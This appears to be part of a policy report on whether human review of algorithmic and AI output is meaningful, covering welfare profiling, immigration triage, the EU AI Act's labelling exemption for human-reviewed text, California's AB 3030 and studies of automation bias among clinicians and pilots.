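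Several things kept this figure low. Clerks had to justify their choice only if it differed from the program's. The EDPS adds that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The clerks formally had the authority that regulators look for, but using it could get them into trouble. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a mixed-methods study of these job centres, identifies policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself as influences on oversight. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines.

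The low figure also missed some human influence. According to HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), many clerks let the computer decide, but others treated the profile as part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. They could adjust a profile without overriding it because they entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions during an interview. A clerk who chose a different answer could get a different profile and then accept it. This would count as agreement with the computer, even though the clerk had effectively made the decision.

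It's also unclear what a correct profile would have been. The labour ministry set the program's thresholds so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle profile and 20% into each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. It did not base the profiles on any statistical analysis of what people needed or how likely they were to find work. An auditor could count how often clerks disagreed with the program, but had no agreed standard for deciding who was right.

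Evidence from child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a program gives the call worker a risk score to help them decide whether to investigate. A technical fault caused the program to display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about the families, which probably helped them notice the wrong scores. This is much better evidence of real review than an override rate alone, because it shows that workers overrode the program more often when it had made a mistake.

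### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Under the Polish rule, clerks had to justify their decision only when they disagreed with the computer. This is the reverse of edit credit, because it makes changing the computer's answer extra work. The UK Home Office reportedly uses a similar rule in IPIC, its tool for identifying and prioritising immigration cases.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with demanding targets and a backlog of cases from accepting recommendations because it is less work.

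The Home Office explained its use of the tool to the ICO, which also handles complaints about freedom of information requests. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones and has a person review every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. Staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in another system to carry it out. The Home Office also says that the tool only suggests which case an official should deal with next and does not recommend granting or refusing anyone's application. The ICO accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, not testing how carefully officials reviewed the recommendations.

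Reviewers who get credit for changes act on weaker suspicion, as the formula from Peh and colleagues showed. Making rejection more work has the opposite effect. A reviewer who cares equally about all four outcomes should reject a recommendation once it is at least 50% likely to be wrong. If rejecting takes extra work that matters to the reviewer as much as one of those outcomes, the threshold rises to 75%. The reviewer would then accept a recommendation they thought was 60% likely to be wrong.

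Privacy International's evidence covers the tool's design and does not show how many wrong recommendations officials have accepted because of it. Asking officials to explain rejections also has good reasons behind it, since it discourages careless or prejudiced ones and helps the people who maintain the software see what it got wrong. An agency could keep these advantages by asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation. The student experiment described in the opening section suggests that giving reasons for accepting can also improve judgement.

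Written explanations are only one deterrent to overriding a system. The EDPS notes that officials may also fear the consequences if the system's recommendation turns out to be right. Its account of Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that performance targets can discourage overrides too. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported and sent debt notices where they did not match. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, partly because the targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The employees had the power to override the system, but time spent finding out that a debt was false reduced their measured output.

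Officials could avoid both kinds of pressure by recording their own judgement before they see the software's output. The EDPS suggests that auditors consider this. An official who reached the same answer would then have proof of real involvement without changing anything. But officials who decide every case from scratch save little time by using the software, so agencies may be willing to do this only for a sample of cases or for the most serious ones.

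### Approval under overload

Even a rule that treated accepting and rejecting alike would fail if officials had no time to check. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts this as a simple condition. Let V be the number of items that need review, L the time each takes to review properly and C the reviewers' available time. Real review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

Naito argues that review becomes nominal once the workload stays above reviewers' capacity. People still approve each item, but they approve some without checking them or check all of them less thoroughly.

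Naito's L includes the time it takes to act on a judgement, such as drafting a reasoned rejection, so rejecting recommendations can add to overload. For example, an official might have 450 minutes a day to check 100 recommendations, at four minutes each. Checking takes 400 minutes, which leaves time for only four rejections if each needs a 12-minute explanation. If ten recommendations are wrong that day, the official must fall behind, check less or accept some that should be rejected.

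The best field evidence that Naito cites comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Research on these promotions found that examiners then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. A lack of authority or experience is unlikely to explain this, because the examiners had become more senior.

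Overload also makes a falling override rate hard to interpret. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers with enough time catch 80% of these, so they override 400 decisions and miss 100 errors. If their workload grows until they catch only 20%, they override 100 and miss 400. A manager who looks only at overrides might think the AI had improved. As Naito points out, institutions respond to the errors they detect, and they detect fewer as review gets worse.

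In Naito's model, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity delays overload by about 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year. Slowing the workload's growth helps much more, so Naito proposes limiting how much material can enter review. The model is theoretical, and it applies mainly where outsiders can submit as much as they like, as with patents and court filings. Job applications may fit too, because applicants can use AI to apply to many more employers. A hospital or police force whose caseload grows slowly may be able to hire enough people to keep up.

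### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that trying to make human involvement more meaningful may be the wrong approach. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and some call for meaningful human input. Green argues that they share the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

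His first main objection is that the evidence suggests people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. In February 2025, Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quoted him on one practical reason for this, that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. His second is that requiring oversight anyway makes flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by saying that an official always has the last word. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official.

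The second and more original objection is Green's point that the agency might not have been allowed to use the software at all without a reviewer. Even a useless reviewer may therefore do harm, and the right comparison may be with a better system or no algorithm, rather than with the same software and no reviewer. Poland's profiling fits this argument quite well, since the ministry could present the program as advisory while clerks followed it more than 96% of the time.

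Green would shift responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. The agency would need something closer to the Allegheny result, showing that its staff override the software more often when it is wrong, because an override rate alone would not be enough.

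Others, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, accept much of this diagnosis but want to keep a human in each decision. CDT's *Humans in the Loop* (2025) recommends that people take part in individual decisions made by AI and that those affected, such as benefit recipients, have a say in how agencies use AI. It admits there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice. An institutional review may decide that a benefits system is good enough on average, but a claimant whose income the system has misread still needs somebody who can correct the mistake.

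Another reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. The EDPS draws on a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues that lists four: the reviewer must have a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to use their power, and intentions that fit the role. Legal tests based on authority cover the first and part of the third. According to the EDPS, Robodebt's employees had the power and understanding to override the system but were working towards the wrong goal. The four conditions are sensible, but meeting them all would not prove that reviewers catch errors.

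Laux (2023), whose proposal the EDPS also describes, starts from distrust of the reviewers. He would rotate them, have several people decide together and let courts hold them to account. He would also require organisations to justify their systems and publish tests of how well the oversight works. His proposal is close to Green's institutional approach but gives more attention to making reviewers reliable. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also argues for keeping human oversight while continuously and rigorously assessing whether it is effective, and warns that without such assessment, oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

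The remaining disagreement is largely about what to do before the evidence exists. Green would make an agency wait until it could show that its reviewers improve decisions. Those who favour continuous assessment would let it start and check this while the system is in use. Waiting protects people from a bad system but may leave them with slow or prejudiced human decisions. Starting first makes sense if the agency can detect mistakes quickly and is willing to withdraw the software. The Polish program ran for about five years, and the government withdrew it after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that it breached data protection standards. The Tribunal objected that the rules on what data the program could use belonged in an act of parliament, so its ruling did not depend on whether the clerks had caught the program's mistakes.

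## The EU labelling exemption for text that a human has reviewed

The EU's AI Act gives publishers a reason to have a person check AI-written text, even if that person changes nothing. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations that use AI to write or alter text on matters of public interest to label it. They may omit the label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Copyright, by contrast, gives credit only for changing the text.

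### Which texts need a label

The duty to label falls on whoever uses the AI system professionally. If a newspaper's journalists write with AI, the newspaper is responsible for the label, not the individual journalists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain which texts the rule covers. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

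The labelling rule covers only text that is available to a fairly large public, aims to inform it, and deals with something that merits public debate, such as politics, public health, consumer safety or the economy. The Commission's examples include a newspaper website's AI-written summary of an article about a town council, a listed company's report to investors, and a storm warning on a meteorological institute's social media page. Fantasy novels, documents on a company's internal network and a consultant's advice to a client don't need a label. The AI-drafted brief from the opening section would therefore need a label or a review only if the company published it.

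Bontcheva, Bechmann and other independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office have written a voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to help organisations comply. It specifies a label with the letters "AI", placed for example above the text or near the headline. The exemption matters more to publishers the more they expect this label to put readers off. It does not cover deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that people could take for real, so a newspaper must label them however carefully its editors have checked them.

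### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Reviewers must at least check that the content is accurate. This is close to verification as this report uses the term, although the Commission does not specify how many facts a reviewer should check or against what evidence.

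Spell-checking and correcting grammar do not count as human review, however many corrections an editor makes. Nor do automated reviews, the mere existence of an editorial policy, or quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance. An editor who checks the facts has met this part of the test, even if every fact is correct.

The alternative is editorial control, in which a responsible editor or editorial body has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds and exercises that control in practice. Approval is one of the options, so an unchanged text can also qualify. The definition leaves some doubt about large newsrooms. The Commission makes fact-checking a minimum requirement for human review, but for editorial control it mentions fact-checking only as one of the grounds for a decision. A publisher might argue that an editor-in-chief who sets the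 standards and can stop any article controls them all, even if nobody checks each one. But approval without substantive engagement is excluded, which counts against that argument.

Someone must also hold editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text and for the review. The holder can be a person, an editorial board or the publishing company. Readers must be able to find the holder's contact details easily, for instance in a website's terms and conditions or a magazine's list of staff.

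The Commission gives several examples of text that qualifies, provided that somebody holds this responsibility:

- a newspaper article, or an AI-written summary of one, that the editor-in-chief has controlled;
- a research centre's blog that has gone through internal peer review;
- a listed company's sustainability report that its compliance staff or similar professionals have reviewed;
- a translation of a human-written article that a person has reviewed;
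- a public safety warning that an official has approved.

A translator who checked a machine translation and left it unchanged would earn nothing under pure edit-distance pay, but that check could qualify the translation for this exemption. The safety warning is the least demanding example because it mentions only the official's approval. Presumably the official must still have examined the warning, since a cursory approval would fail the general test.

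Articles on EU policy that a website posts without review don't qualify for the exemption, and neither does a self-published book on climate change that no competent person has read. AI-written articles that another AI system reviews and edits before a human editor checks the grammar don't qualify either. They may have changed a great deal before publication, with some of the changes made by a person, but no person has examined the substance.

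### AI changes after sign-off

A reviewed text loses the exemption if AI substantively changes it after the editor has signed it off, because the editor approved a particular version and a later rewrite can introduce errors into passages that were correct.

Suppose an editor checks an article reporting that a drug reduced deaths among patients over 70. After the editor approves it, an AI tool shortens the article for the newspaper's phone app and drops "among patients over 70". Readers now see a broader claim that nobody has checked. The newspaper must either have someone review the shorter version or label it.

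It is less clear which changes are substantive. The Commission refers to using AI to "modify, supplement, or reformulate" a text, which could include a purely stylistic rewrite, but says that substantive intervention voids the exemption. Fixing a spelling mistake probably doesn't void it, while shortening an article or writing a new summary probably does. A cautious publisher would have someone check the text again after any AI rewrite. This makes late cosmetic changes by AI more work, which is the opposite of edit credit's effect.

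The rule on late changes covers only changes made by AI. If a human sub-editor cut the same four words after sign-off, the rule would not void the exemption, although readers would be just as misled.

### How the demand for records shrank

The Act does not say how a publisher should prove that a review took place. Commitment 4 of the code covers this, and Bontcheva and colleagues, who drafted the code, asked for less proof in each version.

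| Version of the code | What publishers claiming the exemption would keep |
|---|---|
| First draft, December 2025 | The responsible person's identity, the review measures, the date of approval and a reference to the final approved version |
| Second draft, March 2026 | "Minimal documentation" showing that texts had undergone review, including the responsible person's details and an overview of measures and staff |
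| Final code, June 2026 | A policy with the responsible person's details and an overview of measures and staff, but no records of individual reviews |

Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* (2025) summarised the first draft as requiring a label whenever this documentation was missing. In the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Bontcheva and colleagues said they had made any elements that went beyond the Act voluntary. Even so, the law firm HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026) warned in March that the code would demand more of publishers who reviewed texts informally.

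In May 2025, EMMA and ENPA (2025), which represent European magazine and newspaper publishers, asked that labelling rules not stop editorial teams from using AI when a person properly reviews the final product and someone is responsible for it. They supported clear labels for other synthetic content, so that readers could tell it from professional journalism.

In February 2026, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists argued in *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI-forordningen* that the proposed procedures and documentation would be hard to implement. They also thought the proposals would interfere directly with editorial freedom, which the constitutions of both countries protect, and undermine journalism's exemptions under data protection law.

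The final code largely meets these objections. Media companies that already follow editorial standards under a regulator or self-regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need the written policy, but Bontcheva and colleagues state explicitly that these signatories don't have to document each review. They may record more about a review. The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* presents the code as a way to meet the Act's obligations without adding new ones.

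The Commission tightened its requirements for human review as the code's record-keeping requirements were loosened. Its *Draft guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, open for consultation until 3 June, already did not count grammar checks or cursory approval as human review. The final version added that human review must at least include fact-checking, that automated review is not enough, and that text loses the exemption if AI changes it after sign-off.

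The Commission also made some concessions. It replaced "relevant competence" with "relevant knowledge", allowed publishers to name a job or department instead of a person, and confirmed that media companies could rely on their existing editorial processes. Broadcasters had emphasised these processes in their response to the draft. A letter from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and other associations, described in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), was mainly about deepfakes. But its argument that people stop noticing labels when they see them everywhere also supports exempting reviewed text.

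### Proving a review that changed nothing

Under the guidelines, the legal test no longer favours edits, but a publisher may still find it easier to prove that a review took place if it led to changes. The table shows five ways of handling an AI-written article, assuming that someone holds editorial responsibility and that the publisher has kept the AI's draft and a record of the approval.

| What happens before publication | Exempt? | What the file shows |
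|---|---|---|
| A specialist checks every fact and changes nothing | Yes | An approval |
| A specialist checks every fact and corrects two figures | Yes | An approval and two corrections |
| An editor corrects only the grammar | No | An approval and many changes |
| An editor approves the article unread | No | An approval |
| A specialist checks every fact, then AI rewrites the article | No, unless someone reviews the new version | An approval and many changes |

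The first and fourth articles have identical files, though only one qualifies. An inspector could learn little from a single unchanged article. Suppose the inspector thinks a reviewer is equally likely to check everything or nothing. Suppose also that one draft in ten contains an error, and that a reviewer who checks catches 90% of the errors and makes no other changes. That reviewer leaves 91% of drafts unchanged, while one who checks nothing leaves 100% unchanged. After seeing one unchanged article, the inspector should lower the probability of real review only from 50% to about 48%.

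An inspector can learn more from a long run of unchanged articles. After 30 in a row, the probability that the reviewer is checking the drafts falls to about 6%. But if the AI makes errors in only one draft in a hundred, the probability is still about 43% after 30 unchanged articles, and the inspector would need more than 300 to bring it down to 6%. So as the AI improves, it takes longer to detect a reviewer who checks nothing.

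Such a reviewer could also avoid a suspicious run of unchanged drafts by swapping a few synonyms, and the inspector would have to read the changes to see that they corrected nothing. Genuine corrections are good evidence that somebody checked the text, so a publisher with marked-up drafts can prove review more easily than one whose drafts needed no corrections. Publishers might therefore encourage visible edits even though the law gives no credit for them. There is no evidence yet that they do, and by early December 2026 the rule had applied for only four months.

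The records described in the first draft of the code would have solved only part of this problem. A date and a reference to the final version would show when someone approved a text and which version they approved, but not what they had checked. Someone who approved an article without reading it would probably still fill in the date. The records would be most useful for finding changes made by AI after sign-off, because an inspector could compare the approved version with the published one. They could also expose impossible workloads, such as one person approving 300 long articles in a day.

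### Press freedom and the cost of records

To prove that a review took place, a record would have to list what the reviewer checked and how. The record for a company's sustainability report might list figures and the accounts they came from, while the record for a newspaper investigation might include whom the journalist called to confirm a claim. A government inspector with access to the journalist's record could identify confidential sources, so reporters might leave things out or avoid making calls. To address this, Bontcheva and colleagues state that Commitment 4 must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

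Keeping records also takes time, which matters most for short texts. If a reviewer checks a long article for 20 minutes and spends two more recording the check, the record adds 10% to the work. For a weather warning that takes three minutes to check, the same record adds two-thirds. A hurried reviewer might make up the time by checking the warning for only one minute. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, Lijo's search formula implies that the reviewer would then miss about 49% more errors. A record may still be worthwhile if writing it makes people more careful, as giving reasons did in the student experiment.

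The case for trusting newspapers is that they already answer for what they print. The German Press Council confirmed in *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024) that newsrooms bound by its code are ethically responsible for everything they publish, however they produced it. The council saw no need at the time to label AI-written text. This accountability works when someone notices a mistake and complains. It gives editors a reason to check, but it can't show that they checked a particular article.

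*KI im Mediensektor* (2026), a German article on media regulation, reports that almost all German publishers, broadcasters and journalists have committed in their own codes to keeping a human involved. It also cites a 2025 University of Maryland study which found that nearly one in ten American news articles were written by AI and not labelled as such. That figure doesn't show how many of those articles a person had reviewed, and the reviewed ones might not need a label under the EU's rule.

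The final code's compromise is reasonable for established newspapers, where inspecting individual reviews could do real harm. It is harder to defend for a listed company's sustainability report, which has no confidential journalistic sources to protect. The company could keep a short record of which figures its staff had checked, but the code does not require one.

### Fines and supervision

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount is the limit. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement and can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation.

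Readers can't see whether a review took place, so they are most likely to complain when they find a mistake. A publisher who skips the review and happens to print accurate articles may never attract attention. Falsely claiming a review saves money when the expected fine is lower than both the cost of real review and the cost of using the label. As an invented example, suppose a publisher puts out 10,000 AI-written articles a year, real checks cost €10 per article, or €100,000 in total, and the label would cost more than that in lost readers. If the fine would be €500,000, skipping the checks and claiming a review saves money as long as the yearly chance of a fine is below 20%. The financial incentive to do real reviews therefore depends partly on whether an authority can detect false claims.

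The guidelines give organisations an incentive to sign a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories have carried out the code's measures, and may reduce the fines of those that have. Organisations that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission expects them to compare their own measures with those in the code.

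The code asks most signatories for a policy and an overview of how they carry it out, but the guidelines say that merely having an editorial policy is not enough. An authority that looked only at these documents could clear a publisher whose staff approve everything without reading it.

An inspector could use the policy's overview of staff and the website itself to apply Naito's condition on reviewers' time, without records of individual reviews. If a website publishes 300 AI-written articles a day and a proper fact-check takes 20 minutes, it needs 6,000 minutes of review a day. Two full-time reviewers have about 900 minutes between them, so they can't be checking every article. A shortage this large would show that many of the articles needed a label, though having enough reviewers would not prove that they checked anything.

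## Clinicians who check AI-drafted messages and diagnoses

In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them so, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is much like the one the EU gives publishers. Review alone is enough to qualify, even if the professional changes nothing. Researchers have tested how well doctors review AI output by planting errors in it and counting how many the doctors find.

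### What California requires of a reviewer

The law, Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030), took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). It covers AI-generated messages that health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices send about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a data protection think tank.

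According to the California Legislature's (2024) summary of the bill, any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider" is exempt. The summary's wording does not define review or mention edits, records or a minimum amount of checking, so a Californian doctor could reasonably wonder whether one quick read is enough. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, make fact-checking part of any human review.

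Doctors who break the rule fall under the jurisdiction of the state's medical boards, as the Medical Board of California (2024) noted while the bill was pending. According to a paper for the board's May 2026 meeting, the ordinary standard of care applies to doctors who use AI (Medical Board of California, 2026). A doctor who approves a harmful message could therefore be in trouble even if the message needed no disclaimer. This gives doctors a reason to check messages apart from the exemption, but it matters mainly after something has gone wrong.

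Carolyn Metnick, a health care lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, advises clinics not to let review become a "rubber stamp of approval". She also reports a concern that the disclaimer exemption could give patients a false sense of security. A patient who receives a message without a disclaimer cannot tell whether a doctor wrote it, checked it carefully or just clicked "send".

A clinic that had to prove a doctor had reviewed an AI draft would probably use its electronic health record, which logs when a doctor opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used such logs to time doctors at UC San Diego Health. Like time tracking for translators, the logs show how long a message was open but not whether anyone checked the draft. A record that the doctor had opened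 the patient's test results before approving a draft about them would be more convincing.

By default, the San Diego system also added a notice to the patient that part of the message was generated automatically and "was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. In one example, the notice was already in the AI's draft before the doctor had reviewed or edited it. The notice disclosed the use of AI, but it was not evidence of review, because a doctor who changed nothing could have sent the same notice.

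### Errors planted in replies to patients

In a 2025 experiment described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro and colleagues tested how well 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient questions. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

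At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four faulty drafts. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

The gap between those percentages matters most for rules that reward editing. If at least 13 doctors missed an error and no more than nine sent the draft untouched, at least four edited the draft but left the error in.

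| What the 20 doctors did with a faulty draft | If 7 sent it unedited | If 9 sent it unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Sent it without any edit | 7 | 9 |
| Edited it but left the error | 6 or more | 4 or more |
| Corrected the error | 7 or fewer | 7 or fewer |

At least 36% of the doctors who edited a faulty draft still sent the error to the patient. They may have changed the tone or a different clinical detail. A rule that took edits as proof of oversight would give them the same credit as the doctors who corrected the error.

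Nineteen of the 20 doctors found the AI drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the accurate drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, which would make errors harder to catch as AI improves. All 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. They were also answering fictional patients, and some may have taken more care with real ones.

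### Drafted replies in live use

In real clinics, doctors seem to change the drafts more. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. Physician's Weekly summarises a Stanford pilot in which 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average and spent as long reading and writing as before.

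In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each draft clinicians kept at a Dutch academic hospital. They analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who could start with the AI's draft or a blank page. The system required them to review a draft before sending it. The table gives median times.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
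|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, keeping little of it | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, keeping more of it | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

"Keeping little" means less than 10% of the wording matched the AI draft. About a quarter of all replies kept more than that. For those replies, clinicians spent 14 seconds less writing than when they started from a blank page, but took 19 seconds longer to begin.

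Clinicians may have spent most of the extra 19 seconds reading the draft, so the extra time is not clear evidence of checking. A typical draft in this group had 53 words, which takes about 13 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That would leave little time for comparing the draft with the patient's records, though clinicians may also have checked facts while they were writing.

In San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who did not get them. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time and replies that were 17.9% longer, but no significant change in writing time. The increase in reading time is consistent with closer reading, but the doctors also had more to read.

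Some of the San Diego edits clearly changed the medical advice rather than the tone. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that it might be necessary to consider an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an acute injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. In another case, the doctor kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote the advice about a drug dose.

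Neither study counted the errors that clinicians caught or missed. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues nevertheless infer that the drafts were safe to use, based on how often clinicians adopted them and how much they edited them. That inference is weak because several doctors in Biro's study edited a dangerous message and sent it anyway.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation, where pilots increasingly relied on computers to watch the instruments. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people who had such a computer in a simulated flight with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

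Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed certain points. Half had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the computer sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

The computer failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who relied on it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had no computer. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. On six other occasions the computer gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students made commission errors by following 3.92 of these instructions on average. The correct information was on the same screen, so checking would have taken only a glance.

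Students with the computer still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They underestimated the computer, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. This supports the point from Huang and colleagues' model that people can check a machine too little without trusting it too much.

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted message can follow the draft when it is wrong, for example by approving outdated vaccine advice, or miss something because the draft omits it, such as an urgent warning. Omissions are probably harder to catch by editing because there is no wrong sentence to correct.

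### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Later experiments found that wrong AI suggestions made medical specialists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

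Clinicians' deference to AI may partly be deference to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried, so replacing the AI with a fallible colleague might not solve the problem.

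The clearest trial with a language model took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave half the doctors the original recommendations and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the doctors chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

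Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given the flawed set also got the leading diagnosis right less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. If these scores average all six cases and the flawed set did no harm in the three cases where its advice was sound, the loss on the other three would be about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures how much worse flawed advice is than good advice, not whether doctors would do better without any.

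Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. Accuracy rose overall with AI assistance and fell in only 0.6% of observations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors worse. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist, found no detectable change in the doctors' notes or decisions.

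These results are easier to reconcile once we account for how often the AI was wrong. Suppose doctors who would have been right on their own follow wrong advice a third of the time. If the AI is wrong in half the cases, as in the Pakistani trial's flawed set, its advice turns up to 17% of decisions from right to wrong. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, that figure is at most 0.7%, even though the doctors are just as likely to follow wrong advice. Experiments with many planted errors therefore measure how reviewers respond to a mistake, but not how many patients AI mistakes will harm in an ordinary clinic.

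A reviewer who caught the AI's errors and left its correct answers alone would do better than the AI by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials by Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone. In one trial, access to GPT-4 did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning by a statistically significant amount, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly. At least on these written cases, doctors who departed from the AI's answers did not reliably improve on them.

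### Training, reminders and accountability

The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not eliminate automation bias, and because every doctor had it, the trial can't show whether it reduced the bias.

Skitka's report describes a further experiment that did vary the training, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the computer's instructions, and another that they must. A third group was told to verify and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" whenever the computer issued an instruction.

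Students told that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told that they had to verify followed 3.31, but the difference was not statistically significant. Teaching students about the errors reduced the average to 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors. Neither the on-screen reminder nor a second crew member reduced either kind of error.

This is discouraging for a rule like AB 3030, because an instruction to review resembles the instruction to verify. Doctors have more reason to check than students in a flight simulator, since they have patients and licences to think about. But checking took the students much less work, because the right answer was already in front of them.

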